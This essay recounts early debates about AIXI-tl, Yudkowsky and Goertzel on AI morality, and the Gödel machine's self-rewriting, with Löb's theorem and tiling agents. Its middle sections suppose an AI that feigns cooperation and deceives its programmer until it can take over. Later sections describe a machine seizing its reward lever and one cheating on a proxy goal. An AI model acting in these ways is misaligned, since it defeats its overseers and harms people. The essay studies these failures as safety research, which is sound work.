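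Yudkowsky rejected the guess because he thought Gödel's theorem gives humans no such advantage. The theorem shows that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and the system can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, one also has to know that the system is consistent. People believe this mainly because nobody has found a contradiction yet, which is induction from experience, and AIXI-tl can do induction as well.

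He expected AIXI-tl to start by learning something like a standard system of mathematics from the first few examples. As soon as it lost a reward by misjudging a Gödel sentence, it would move to a more complicated set of rules that got the sentence right. Eventually it would learn whatever procedure the questioner used to mark the answers. He thought humans would do much worse. Someone who had earned a long run of rewards by answering "true" to every Gödel sentence would probably also answer "true" to a sentence claiming that that person will never call it true, which would make the sentence false.

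Yudkowsky was right about Gödel, but he assumed that AIXI-tl learns from experience about as freely as AIXI does. AIXI-tl takes its actions only from programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward, and this restriction can interfere with learning. A later LessWrong post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, tries to show how with a simple game. The player sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses button 0 or button 1. After either press, the player sees a 256-bit string s that produces h when put through SHA-512, a standard scrambling function that is practically impossible to reverse. Button 1 also pays a dollar, so a human ignores the strings and presses it.

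AIXI would probably do the same. After many rounds, the shortest explanation of its observations is that every h comes from some s, because a program that stores 256 bits and calculates the other 512 is shorter than one that stores both strings. AIXI-tl, however, has to choose a button after seeing the new h and before seeing its s, and it cannot prove that a matching s exists without something like a search through 2^256 strings. So it has to treat the current round as a possible exception to the pattern, and then also has to consider other exceptions, such as that in this round alone button 0 gives the reward. Past rounds never count against that idea, because the exception is always the present round, so with an unlucky prior AIXI-tl presses 0 forever.

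A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the dollar, and that an agent that loses this game would also lose if both strings were pure noise. The objection doesn't quite work, because AIXI-tl can check the best explanation of the current string when the strings are noise, but not when a hash is used. But the post offers no proof, even for its claim about what AIXI would do. If the post is right, the game meets Yudkowsky's terms at least as well as the task he had in mind.

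### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The task was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Two players each choose, once and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs, with the row player's reward first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
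| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The textbook advice is to defect, because that earns one point more whatever the other player does. Against an exact copy in exactly the same situation, however, two of the four outcomes can't happen. Identical programs with identical inputs produce identical outputs, so the players get either 3 each or 1 each. A human who realises this cooperates and gets 3. (The human's opponent has to be a perfect copy too, presumably a simulation of their brain. Nobody can make one yet, but no law of physics seems to forbid it.)

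AIXI-tl can't predict its copy by running it, because each candidate program inside AIXI-tl gets only t steps per cycle, while the whole agent needs about t·2^l. If t is 1,000 and l is 20, the copy needs about a billion steps to choose its move, but a candidate simulating it has to stop after a thousand. A bigger t doesn't help, since the number of steps the copy needs grows by the same factor, and a bigger l widens the gap.

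Humans can't simulate their own brains in their heads either, but they can cooperate with their copies by reasoning that whatever they decide, the copy will decide too. Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI-tl has no equivalent of this reasoning. Hutter's framework separates the agent's actions from the environment's responses, and the copy is part of the environment. Nothing in the formula represents the agent's choice and the copy's choice as results of the same calculation.

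This doesn't settle how AIXI-tl would play, because an agent can learn that two things go together without knowing why. One very short program for the environment gives 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it predicts the agent's reward perfectly even though it contains no copy of the agent. Suppose an agent that averages over hypotheses as AIXI does gives this "mirror" program weight m and gives the remaining weight to programs in which the opponent's move is unrelated to the agent's. Cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting under the mirror program and 1 point less under the others, so the agent cooperates if 2m > 1 − m, or m > 1/3.

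An agent that has mostly played against strangers will probably assign the mirror program a probability well below one third, so Yudkowsky's prediction is reasonable for a single game. The prediction is weaker for repeated games. If both copies keep receiving the same inputs, the copy will cooperate whenever AIXI-tl does, and the reward will rise from 1 to 3. AIXI-tl might need only a few rounds to learn to cooperate, as long as its prior allows it to try.

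The dilemma also does not support Yudkowsky's broader claim about AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody could build one, and only AIXI-tl could physically play this game.

### Does the dilemma refute Hutter?

Taken literally, the sentence in Hutter's abstract is false if a bounded human earns 3 in this contest and AIXI-tl earns 1. His theorem is narrower and covers only programs' justified estimates of future reward. These estimates are averages over many environments, so AIXI-tl can still do badly in any particular one. In the abstract of his longer account, Hutter called AIXI-tl "effectively more intelligent" than its bounded rivals, where "effectively" refers to a ranking of programs by their justified estimates.

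The comparison also has the difficulty that the two contestants are in different environments, since the human plays against a human and AIXI-tl plays against AIXI-tl. A human who took AIXI-tl's place against the same defecting opponent would get 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and so would do no better than AIXI-tl. Hutter's theory compares agents that face the same environment, and its guarantees don't cover a contest in which the environment depends on who is playing.

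Yudkowsky could still call the contest fair, because every contestant plays against its own copy. The concern is also sensible, since software is much easier to copy than people are. An agent that can't cooperate with its own copies has a serious practical weakness, even if it is optimal in Hutter's sense.

It is unclear whether humans would do better. Some decision theorists recommend defecting even against a perfect copy, because your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. A human who takes their advice earns 1, just like AIXI-tl. When the 2003 argument came up again on LessWrong years later, one reader complained that Yudkowsky was grading minds on a cherry-picked selection of games, and that for every game that rewards some feature of a decision theory, another punishes it. A second reader replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. That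 is true, but most of the disagreement is about the special case of playing it against an exact copy.

Yudkowsky kept working on the subject and co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studies the one-shot game between programs that can read each other's source code. Other researchers later designed universal agents that can model their own copies. The objection became common knowledge on LessWrong. *AIXI and Existential Despair* mentions in passing that a physical approximation of AIXI could not recognise itself in a mirror, and treats this as one of the approximation's milder failures.

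Hutter could have pointed out the gap between his abstract and his theorem, but there is no sign that he joined the thread. He knew about the list, as his web page for the 2000 paper links to "Discussion in the AGI mailing list (2002, 2003)". In the excerpts on his site, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one correspondent calls the work of Hutter and Schmidhuber "great stuff, just subtly misleading in certain respects". Another, evidently Goertzel, says that AIXI-tl will provably be as intelligent as any other program of its length, give or take some constant factors that may be very large. The copy dilemma challenges this loose reading of the theorem, but the excerpts include neither the dilemma nor the argument about safety.

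### The "practice loss"

The argument about safety started from Yudkowsky's summary of how Goertzel hoped to make Novamente moral. Programmers would raise a young AI, give it feedback on moral questions, and learn about machine morality along the way, with only an informal theory to guide them. Goertzel called this "almost a good summary" but said it made him sound too sure. He didn't know whether an informal theory would be enough, and he was open to finding during the work that he needed a systematic one.

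Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was relying on experience to tell him whether he needed a theory, and that some mistakes produce no warning until it is too late. In his example, a programmer believes that all morality is rational self-interest and that AIs can improve themselves at a linear rate at most. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation pays, and punishes it whenever it doesn't cooperate. The AI behaves well, as the programmer's theory predicts.

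In Yudkowsky's story, the AI eventually becomes intelligent enough to see that the programmer is wrong on both counts. It can improve much faster than the programmer believes, and it would gain more by turning humans into computing material than by trading with them. It also knows what deception is, because explaining the selfish case for cooperation requires explaining what cooperation protects against. So it makes up a pleasant theory about a future economy shared by humans and AIs, and offers to design a better antibiotic if it is allowed to experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the whole solar system into a computer.

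Yudkowsky called this kind of outcome a "silent catastrophic failure". Researchers now discuss a very similar worry under the name "deceptive alignment". To test whether Goertzel could foresee such failures, Yudkowsky offered to try to show that Goertzel's training strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out the human species. If he succeeded and Goertzel hadn't noticed the problem, he asked, would Goertzel accept this as a "practice loss"? Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it. He wanted Goertzel to admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than humans, but did not ask him to stop work on Novamente.

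AIXI suited Yudkowsky's argument because its definition is complete, so nobody can add a component to it. The inventor of an unfinished design could always answer his criticism by saying that some future component would fix the problem. Yudkowsky said that Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had done this when they argued about reinforcement learning. He also thought that anyone who knew how to create a mental ability should be able to tell at once whether AIXI has it. He concluded that a researcher who could not find what was deadly in AIXI would not know how to put anything safe into Novamente.

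The test can refute the claim that the right feedback will make any sufficiently intelligent system moral, because a single well-defined system that would go wrong under that feedback is a counterexample. Goertzel's claim was about Novamente, though, and a failure in AIXI carries over to Novamente only if the two share whatever caused it. After a practice loss, Goertzel would have had to explain which part of Novamente prevents the failure, but the loss would not have shown that Novamente was dangerous.

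Yudkowsky was also confident of a result he had not derived in this message. His story is about an imaginary selfish AI, not AIXI.

### Goertzel's case for learning by experiment

Goertzel first replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. He was typing at 90 words a minute between other jobs and had to leave for a funding meeting in half an hour. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was a poor guide to what he and his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better and worked on much of the time.

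Yudkowsky answered that a project is no less dangerous because its researchers are overworked, and that being too busy to study a danger is a reason to postpone the project. He was right about that, but he admitted that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI either, and said he had spotted three fundamental differences as soon as he read the mathematical definition. Goertzel's point that he knew his own system better was fair, but it didn't answer Yudkowsky, because in this exchange Goertzel named nothing in Novamente that made it safer than AIXI.

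Goertzel's main reply was that he suspected he could learn considerably more about general AI only by experimenting with real systems. He noted that Legg was more optimistic about what mathematics could teach them. Goertzel expected the mathematics to become really useful only once it developed alongside practical work. He wasn't even sure that a systematic theory of machine morality was possible with what they knew in 2003.

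Goertzel's case for experiments works only if a dangerous AI would sometimes give itself away while it is still weak. Suppose a researcher thinks an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If both kinds would behave perfectly during training, a thousand days of good behaviour would not change those odds. But if a dangerous AI would give itself away on one day in a hundred, 300 good days would reduce the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to about 5%.

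In Yudkowsky's story, the selfish AI doesn't have to hide anything early on, because cooperating is in its interest until it becomes powerful. Experiments could still have helped. The programmer believed the AI would improve linearly, which people can check by measuring how quickly it improves, although slow progress at first wouldn't guarantee slow progress later. The programmer also believed that a superintelligence would rather trade with humans than use them as raw material, but the only direct test of that is to build one. Goertzel's method works for mistakes that show up while the system is still weak, but he gave no reason to think that all the important ones do.

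### An argument from unpublished theory

Goertzel agreed that AI morality is a "deep and nonobvious challenge" and said Yudkowsky had done a great job of showing this. He did not agree that Yudkowsky's published writings had shown that it "has no significant probability of going right by accident". He accepted that a silent catastrophe was clearly possible, but he had seen nothing that would give even an intuitive estimate of how likely it was.

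Yudkowsky answered "That is correct" to the first point. He based his conclusion on a theory he had not written down, which he thought would take a book to explain. According to this theory, a moral AI must contain a critical piece of information too long to arise by chance. It can only come from existing humans, or from repeating the conditions of human evolution with impossible precision. He thought that even a morally flawed AI that didn't kill everyone would be about as hard to create. On the second point, he said that the outcome isn't the sort of thing anyone could formally prove, because it depends on how people and an AI interact. But he said that every human error about AI morality he had come across could lead to this type of failure.

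The argument about chance does not directly apply to Goertzel's plan, because he intended to train a mind with feedback from people rather than generate one at random. Such feedback is one way of getting information from existing humans. Yudkowsky therefore had to show that the training would fail to pass on the right information, and for this he relied on the silent failures, for which he had no probability estimate.

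Yudkowsky knew that he was asking for trust. He thought that when an expert's reasoning is too long to follow, people can check the conclusions that are easier to verify and then decide how far to believe the rest. He said that he had seen immediately that AIXI could not handle what he called "Golden correlations", a concept he had explained to only two people, and that he had worked out the copy dilemma as an example others could check.

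Yudkowsky's dilemma is clever and suggests that he understood something about AIXI that others on the list had missed. But he deliberately chose a task unrelated to Friendliness. He could be right about how two identical programs play a game and wrong about whether human feedback can make an AI moral, so checking the first claim should raise one's confidence in the second only a little. He himself warned that anyone who defers to a distant expert has to allow for the possibility of being bamboozled.

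Goertzel was not persuaded. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had still not seen a clear logical argument that an advanced AI built without a proven safe design would very probably end humanity. LessWrong readers looking for the detailed critique of AIXI that Yudkowsky had planned to write could find only the old messages on the AGI list.

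Another LessWrong commenter complained in 2012 that Yudkowsky had had nine years to prove mathematically that AIXI would do something evil. Someone replied that it is easy to specify formally what AIXI will do, but proving that this is not what people want would also require a formal specification of what people want, which nobody had.

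## The Gödel machine and changes to its own goal

Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can do anything, the programmer has to write its goal as a mathematical function. The machine may then rewrite any part of itself, even the goal, if it can first prove that the change is an improvement. When people asked what would stop the machine from wrecking itself, Schmidhuber always pointed to the proof requirement.

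### How the machine works

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with unusual software. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, a book chapter from 2005, divides the initial software into two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world. It may be a poor problem solver to begin with, or something as elaborate as AIXI-tl. The other part is a proof searcher, which looks for a better program to replace the present one. It works like this:

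1. The programmer supplies axioms. They describe how the hardware passes from one state to the next, what each operation costs, what the programmer knows about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the text of the initial software, and the utility function u. The software can contain a full description of itself, much as a program can print its own text.
2. The searcher runs many small programs, or "proof techniques". Each one writes a proof line by line and can also write a candidate replacement program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. A technique can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what part of the machine's memory contains at that moment, so it cannot slip in an invalid step.
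3. A technique can ask for a check of its last line. The check succeeds if the line is a "target theorem", a statement that switching to *switchprog* at a given time t₁ has higher utility than not switching: u(switch at t₁) > u(don't switch at t₁).
4. If the check succeeds and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to *switchprog*. The new program can overwrite everything except a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data.

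The target theorem needs a date because the machine has a limited life. Typically, u is the expected total reward from now until the machine stops working, so a rewrite that takes a year to yield any benefit is useless in the machine's last month.

The searcher gives more time to shorter techniques. In phase i, a technique of n bits gets 2^(i−n) steps, so a 10-bit technique gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. This makes the search as fast as the best technique, up to a constant factor, but the factor doubles with every extra bit of the technique's length. Hutter's AIXI-tl can never remove such factors. Schmidhuber thought the great advantage of the Gödel machine was that it could remove them by replacing its own searcher.

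Schmidhuber expected modest rewrites to be the easiest to prove useful. In one of his examples, it is eight in the evening, the machine's goal includes avoiding hunger, the fridge is empty and the shops close at half past eight. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying in, and it can leave the rest of its program unchanged. He also thought that a machine with a hundred years to live might prove that it should spend ten of them building itself faster hardware.

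### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber uses his Global Optimality Theorem to answer the objection that a machine that accepts the first improvement it can prove might settle for a small gain and miss a much larger one. The theorem applies to any formalisable utility function u and assumes that the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

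The proof takes a few lines. At time t₁ the machine can either switch or keep searching. The utility of continuing to search includes the value of every later program that the searcher might find and switch to. If the searcher would soon find a better rewrite, waiting would have higher utility than switching now, and the machine could not prove the target theorem.

Suppose the machine has 100 steps left and earns a reward of 1 per step. It has found a program A that would earn 2 per step but never improve further, for a total of 200. If the searcher would find a program B, earning 3 per step, after 10 more steps, waiting is worth 10 + 90·3 = 280 and the machine should reject A. If finding B would take 60 steps, waiting is worth only 60 + 40·3 = 180 and the machine should accept A. The break-even point is 50 steps. To accept A, the machine therefore has to prove a claim about everything its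 own searcher might discover in the next 50 steps, which is difficult.

The theorem is correct, but it establishes optimality in a weaker sense than the word suggests. It compares the rewrite only with what the searcher could find, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever prove a target theorem. Schmidhuber acknowledged this, noting that for some environments and utility functions no target theorem has a proof, and that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove.

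Consistency is also too weak a condition. An axiom that a certain berry is edible may be consistent with all the others and still be false, and a machine with that axiom could prove that it ought to feed the berry to everyone. The axioms have to be true for the rewrite to actually be good.

### The answers about goals

Schmidhuber applied the same rule to the goal. The machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. In the 2005 chapter, he considered whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function with unfounded promises of big rewards. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its *present* utility function.

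Suppose a machine sorts letters, has 100 steps left, and has a utility function u that counts the letters it puts in the right bag. It reads every address in full and sorts 10 letters per step, so leaving it alone is worth 1,000. Three possible changes to its goal have these results:

| New goal | What the machine then does | Score by the new goal | Score by u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million points for each letter on the floor | Drops 10 letters per step | 1 billion | 0 |
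| One point for each letter whose postcode matches its bag | Reads only postcodes and sorts 18 letters per step, of which 5% have a wrong postcode | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| The same postcode goal, in a machine that will find a way to cheat | Sorts as above for 10 steps, then prints matching postcodes on 50 letters per step | 4,680 | about 171 |

The machine rejects the bogus goal of earning points for dropped letters because 0 is less than 1,000. The legitimate postcode goal is cruder than u but quicker to work with, so the machine should adopt it if it can find the proof. Bostrom later allowed a similar exception to goal-content integrity, in which an agent drops part of its utility function because storing it takes too many resources.

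At the moment of the switch, the cheating machine has the same new goal as the honest one and behaves in the same way. The damage comes ten steps later, when it judges its options by postcodes and no longer uses u. Another questioner asked what prevents later changes from being destructive, since the target theorem seems to cover only the first change, which may overwrite the proof searcher. "This is fully taken care of," Schmidhuber replied. The machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful by the present u, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. In the example, a score of 171 is less than 1,000, so if the machine's axioms are true, it cannot prove that the change is good.

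This is a good answer to the question as asked. Once the machine has adopted the postcode goal, its program no longer needs to refer to u. The old goal then controls the machine's behaviour only because the machine proved beforehand that its successor would serve that goal.

Schmidhuber seems to have had the general rule from the start, in the main text of the paper he first released in 2003. The two sharper answers grew out of questions at talks and by email. He had a web page answering frequent questions by 2004, and both answers are in the 2005 chapter, where he mentions having fielded such questions over the previous half year, so the 2006 version of the paper only repeated them. He has hardly changed them since. In a later lecture, which the website Serious Science published as *Gödel Machine*, he again raised the question about destructive changes and answered that this is "fully taken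 care of".

The chapter also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. Under this version the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. Its goals could then drift in any respect that does not affect u. For example, if u does not depend on the colour of the bags, the letter sorter might come to prefer red ones. This preference would not lower u, but the people who wrote u may have cared about something they forgot to include.

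### A goal can be safe from change and still be a bad goal

Schmidhuber's rule protects any utility function u. It answers the objection about goal change as long as the axioms are true, but it does not prevent signal capture if u is a sum of rewards. In Schmidhuber's standard example, u is the expected sum of future reward inputs.

Schmidhuber himself noted that in some environments, which he called uninteresting, a machine gets the most reward by becoming stupid. If its task is to repeat an action that activates its pleasure centre as quickly as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In his survey of the history and future of AI, *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) also acknowledged that an optimal rewrite may destroy the searcher. Ring and Orseau later devised a formal test of a similar trade, the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent is offered reward in exchange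 for its intelligence.

These environments may be uninteresting, but they need not be rare for a capable machine, because any environment becomes one of them if the machine can seize its reward channel. The hardware stops *switchprog* from writing a high number into the input, but the machine can still act on the outside source of that input.

Such a rewrite may be among the easiest to prove worthwhile. Suppose that rewards are at most 1 per step, the machine has 100 steps left, and it earns 0.6 per step by honest work. A program that holds down a reward lever earns 100, the maximum. Waiting one step loses 0.4, so waiting is worth at most 99.6, which proves the target theorem. In the earlier example, the machine could accept program A only by proving that its searcher would not find something better soon. Here the ceiling on rewards makes that proof unnecessary, because no program could earn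 more. The proof fails if the axioms give people a good enough chance of stopping a machine that has seized the lever. In that case, as with AIXI, whether the machine seizes the lever depends on the size of that risk.

Unlike AIXI's reward, the Gödel machine's utility function u can refer to the state of the environment as well as to the machine's inputs. A programmer could therefore define u in terms of letters in bags instead of the readings of a letter counter, and a machine with that goal would gain nothing by tampering with the counter. But the axioms would then have to define what a letter is, what a bag is, and how the machine's observations relate to both. This is hard even for sorting letters, and nobody knows how to do it for human welfare. Schmidhuber left the goal to the user, who could supply any utility function.

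Wei Dai raised objections to the Gödel machine on SL4 in October 2004. He wrote that its axioms might have bugs that the machine could not fix and that its utility function might be carelessly specified. For a general AI, he did not see how anyone could define a utility function safely. He thought the problem came from AIXI and that Schmidhuber did not seem to address it. Yudkowsky replied on 22 October, agreeing that this summed up the whole problem of Friendly AI. But he thought it "hardly fair" to blame Schmidhuber "unless he's planning to actually build a Godel Machine".

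Schmidhuber had promised only that the machine would keep its goal, not that the goal would be good. Yudkowsky objected instead that the machine might not be able to prove what it needed to prove.

### The dispute of October 2004

In the same discussion, under the subject line *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky argued that a Gödel machine cannot easily replace its own proof checker, because it would have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Results by Gödel and the logician Martin Löb seem to make such a proof impossible.

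Goertzel, who had read the paper some time before, suspected that this demanded too much. The machine might need to prove only that any statement the new checker accepts is either true or one the old checker would also have accepted. Dai thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the paper. In his view, a new theorem prover is meant to be faster, so the machine needs to prove only that the new prover proves exactly the same theorems as the old one.

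Yudkowsky answered that replacing a program with a faster equivalent is an improvement only if the original program works. If a machine's first program keeps pressing a button that gives it something like a nasty electric shock, a rewrite that doubles its speed doubles the shocks. The target theorem requires an improvement in expected utility, so the machine would have to assume that its own reasoning works, which is the assumption that causes the trouble.

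Yudkowsky then sketched a repair along the lines Goertzel and Dai had suggested. If the machine rewrote its proof checker, the new checker could accept only what the old one would have accepted. The machine would judge all other rewrites by expected utility. But this would require parts that the machine could not modify, which would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that it can rewrite everything. Yudkowsky warned that his sketch might contain a catastrophic flaw, since he had not formalised it.

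Dai did not think the machine needed permanent parts. In his view, one could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove a new checker useful is to prove that it accepts the same proofs, but faster. Yudkowsky wanted to know which axioms would do this. He had never seen a formal system for proving theorems about expected utility, let alone one in which a program proves theorems about the expected utility of its own theorem prover.

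No reply from Schmidhuber is known. The dispute remained informal for years, and in that form Dai's side was at least as persuasive as the other. A machine can prove that two checkers accept the same proofs, but it has difficulty using that result to make a decision, because it must also show that acting on those proofs will turn out well.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". The formula □P → P then means that if T proves P, P is true. Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this formula only if it can already prove P, although one would expect a sensible system to accept the formula for every P.

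The argument resembles an old joke about the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Using Gödel's methods, one can construct a sentence L that amounts to "If T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then:

1. By construction, T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. If T proves L, it proves □L → P. It can also confirm its own proof of L, which gives □L, so it proves P. T is strong enough to follow this argument about itself, and therefore proves □L → □P.
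3. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. By checking that proof, it also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

If T proves □P → P for every sentence P, then by this argument T proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. When P is 0 = 1, the assumption □P → P means that T is consistent, so the theorem includes Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

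Given a finished proof of P, T can still check each line and derive P. But T cannot guarantee in general that proofs not yet examined will have true conclusions, and a machine that builds a successor needs that guarantee.

### Why a machine cannot trust its successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper, announced on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They refined the work at two research workshops, one with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. A tiling agent approves building a very similar agent with similar goals, which can then approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. In the most straightforward formal version, the agent cannot approve building such a successor.

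*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents the derivation most clearly, using a design very close to the Gödel machine. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. It also has a clever component that the designers do not fully trust, the suggester, which proposes another action and must supply a proof in T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not. The same rule applies when the proposed action is to build a successor or rewrite the agent's own code.

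Suppose the suggester proposes to build a successor of the same design, with a default at least as good as the old one. A human designer would approve, and would reason as follows:

1. Whatever the successor observes, it will either take its default action or take another action after proving that it is at least as good.
2. What the successor proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default, and therefore at least as well as the old default.

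The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. But if the successor uses the same axioms T, step 2 is the general guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out. If T included that guarantee, it would prove that each possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. The letter sorter could then prove that burning the post is at least as good as leaving it alone.

If T is instead a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, the agent stays consistent but cannot complete the argument, so it rejects a successor that is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares add that their agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its default is to keep using the same design in later steps, and that this makes it very difficult for the suggester ever to prove its target theorem. An agent whose default is to do nothing only has to prove that a proposal is better than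 a known alternative, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that it is better than keeping the current design, whose future behaviour depends on proofs the machine hasn't found yet.

Schmidhuber wrote that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all further self-changes, so that all levels of self-improvement collapse into one. This is true once the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way of getting one. This obstacle does not refute the Global Optimality Theorem, which concerns only rewrites that the machine has proved to be good. It also does not refute Schmidhuber's answer about destructive changes, since a machine that never rewrites itself makes no destructive rewrites.

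This matters most when the Gödel machine improves its own proof searcher, the kind of improvement that made the design exciting. Suppose a machine may spend up to half of its life searching for proofs. It spends a quarter of its life doubling the speed of its searcher, the next eighth doubling it again, the next sixteenth doubling it once more, and so on. Each stage does as much work as the first, so ten stages would do ten times that work in less than half of the machine's life. But to start, the machine has to trust what its faster successor will prove, and it can't use the argument a human would give for that trust.

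A successor that will never act on another proof causes no such difficulty, because the original machine has no future proofs to trust. Examples are the program that holds down the reward lever and a fixed routine for sorting letters. This is awkward for Schmidhuber's design, because it would be harder for the machine to justify becoming a better Gödel machine than to justify becoming a simple device that can no longer improve itself.

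Schmidhuber's general reply to complaints about what the machine cannot prove was that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". But people do replace one proof checker with a faster one that accepts the same proofs. They act on the belief that standard mathematics is consistent, which, as Yudkowsky had told Legg, rests on experience and not on proof. A programmer can give the machine the same belief as an extra axiom. The machine can then trust a successor that lacks the axiom, but the same problem recurs with a successor that has it.

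### The button that never gets pressed

An example from Fallenstein and Soares suggests that it would be unwise to let the machine trust itself and hope that the contradiction never comes up in practice. An agent's goal is for someone to press a button at some point, no matter when. In each step, it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation in the next step.

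The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or prove that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button, even though each step of the reasoning looks sound. This is called the procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses ZFC does not put off pressing the button indefinitely. It cannot prove that its future self is trustworthy, so it cannot justify waiting and takes its default action, which is to press the button. The same lack of trust keeps the agent from improving itself, and any repair has to allow self-improvement without also allowing indefinite delay.

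The paradox depends very little on formal logic and needs only an agent that trusts its later self enough. Christiano and others had designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but the procrastination paradox occurs there in almost the same form. Fallenstein and Soares admit that real machines will not reason about the world by formal proof. They defend the model by arguing that a self-improving AI would probably use formal proof to become very confident about its successor's code, and that similar problems are likely to come up in other frameworks.

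### Repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the simplest repair, which is to have each successor use slightly weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the machine uses only ZFC and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Yudkowsky compared this to telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that get shorter when a cell divides.

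Starting with T₁₀₀₀ instead does not remove the limit, and each generation is worse at mathematics than its parent. It is also odd for a machine to approve of a successor only because the successor is weaker. People do not seem to reason about their future selves this way. According to the abstract in the *Tiling Agents* announcement, such methods show that an agent can avoid the obstacle, but they address the underlying puzzles about rational coherence "only partially".

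Fallenstein and Soares thought a different result was more promising. There is an infinite sequence of sound axiom systems (systems that prove only true statements) in which each system trusts the *next* one, so a machine can move along the sequence forever. But this trust covers only statements that claim something holds at every time step, where a finite computation can check any single step. "The AI does not destroy the world before step n, for any n" is such a statement if the environment is computable, because if it is false, it fails at some definite step.

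Comparisons of utility involve sums over an endless future, but discounting later rewards puts them in this form. Suppose that each reward is between 0 and 1 and counts half as much as the one before, starting with a weight of 1. Then everything after step 10 can add at most about 0.002 to the total. A new plan is at least as good as an old one if, at every step, the new plan's discounted total so far plus the most it could still earn is at least the old plan's discounted total so far. Each of these comparisons is a finite calculation. A machine that uses one system in the sequence can therefore trust its successor's proofs about discounted utility, provided that the rewards and discount factors are computable fractions.

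This is progress, because the machine can justify an unlimited series of rewrites while keeping its goal. But the method changes Schmidhuber's design considerably. He allowed any utility function that someone can formalise, whereas this method needs one that a computer can evaluate step by step and that gives less and less weight to the future. The machine's successors must also come from a prescribed sequence of axiom systems, so it is no longer free to adopt any program. Fallenstein and Christiano, with Jessica Taylor, later used reflective oracles instead of proofs. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, and they let agents reason about one another.

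In 2004, Yudkowsky said he wanted an AI that could weigh the merits of classical mathematics against those of intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some of the classical rules of proof. An agent that moves along a fixed sequence of trusted systems does not make this comparison, and it never has to decide whether its standards of proof are good.

### Tests instead of proofs

Michael Roy Ames, a participant in the 2004 discussion, thought the whole approach was too strict. He wrote that people do not stop functioning when they meet such paradoxes, because they accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on. He argued that an AI should check its changes against reality, as scientists do, even when it can prove from its axioms that the changes are correct.

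Schmidhuber had already built systems that worked somewhat like this. In the 1990s his group used the success-story algorithm, in which a program changes itself and occasionally undoes changes that were not followed by a lasting rise in its rate of reward. He reported that such learners had solved a complex task in a setting they could only partly observe. The Gödel machine was meant to improve on this, because a proof can be much quicker than waiting a whole lifetime to measure a change's full effect.

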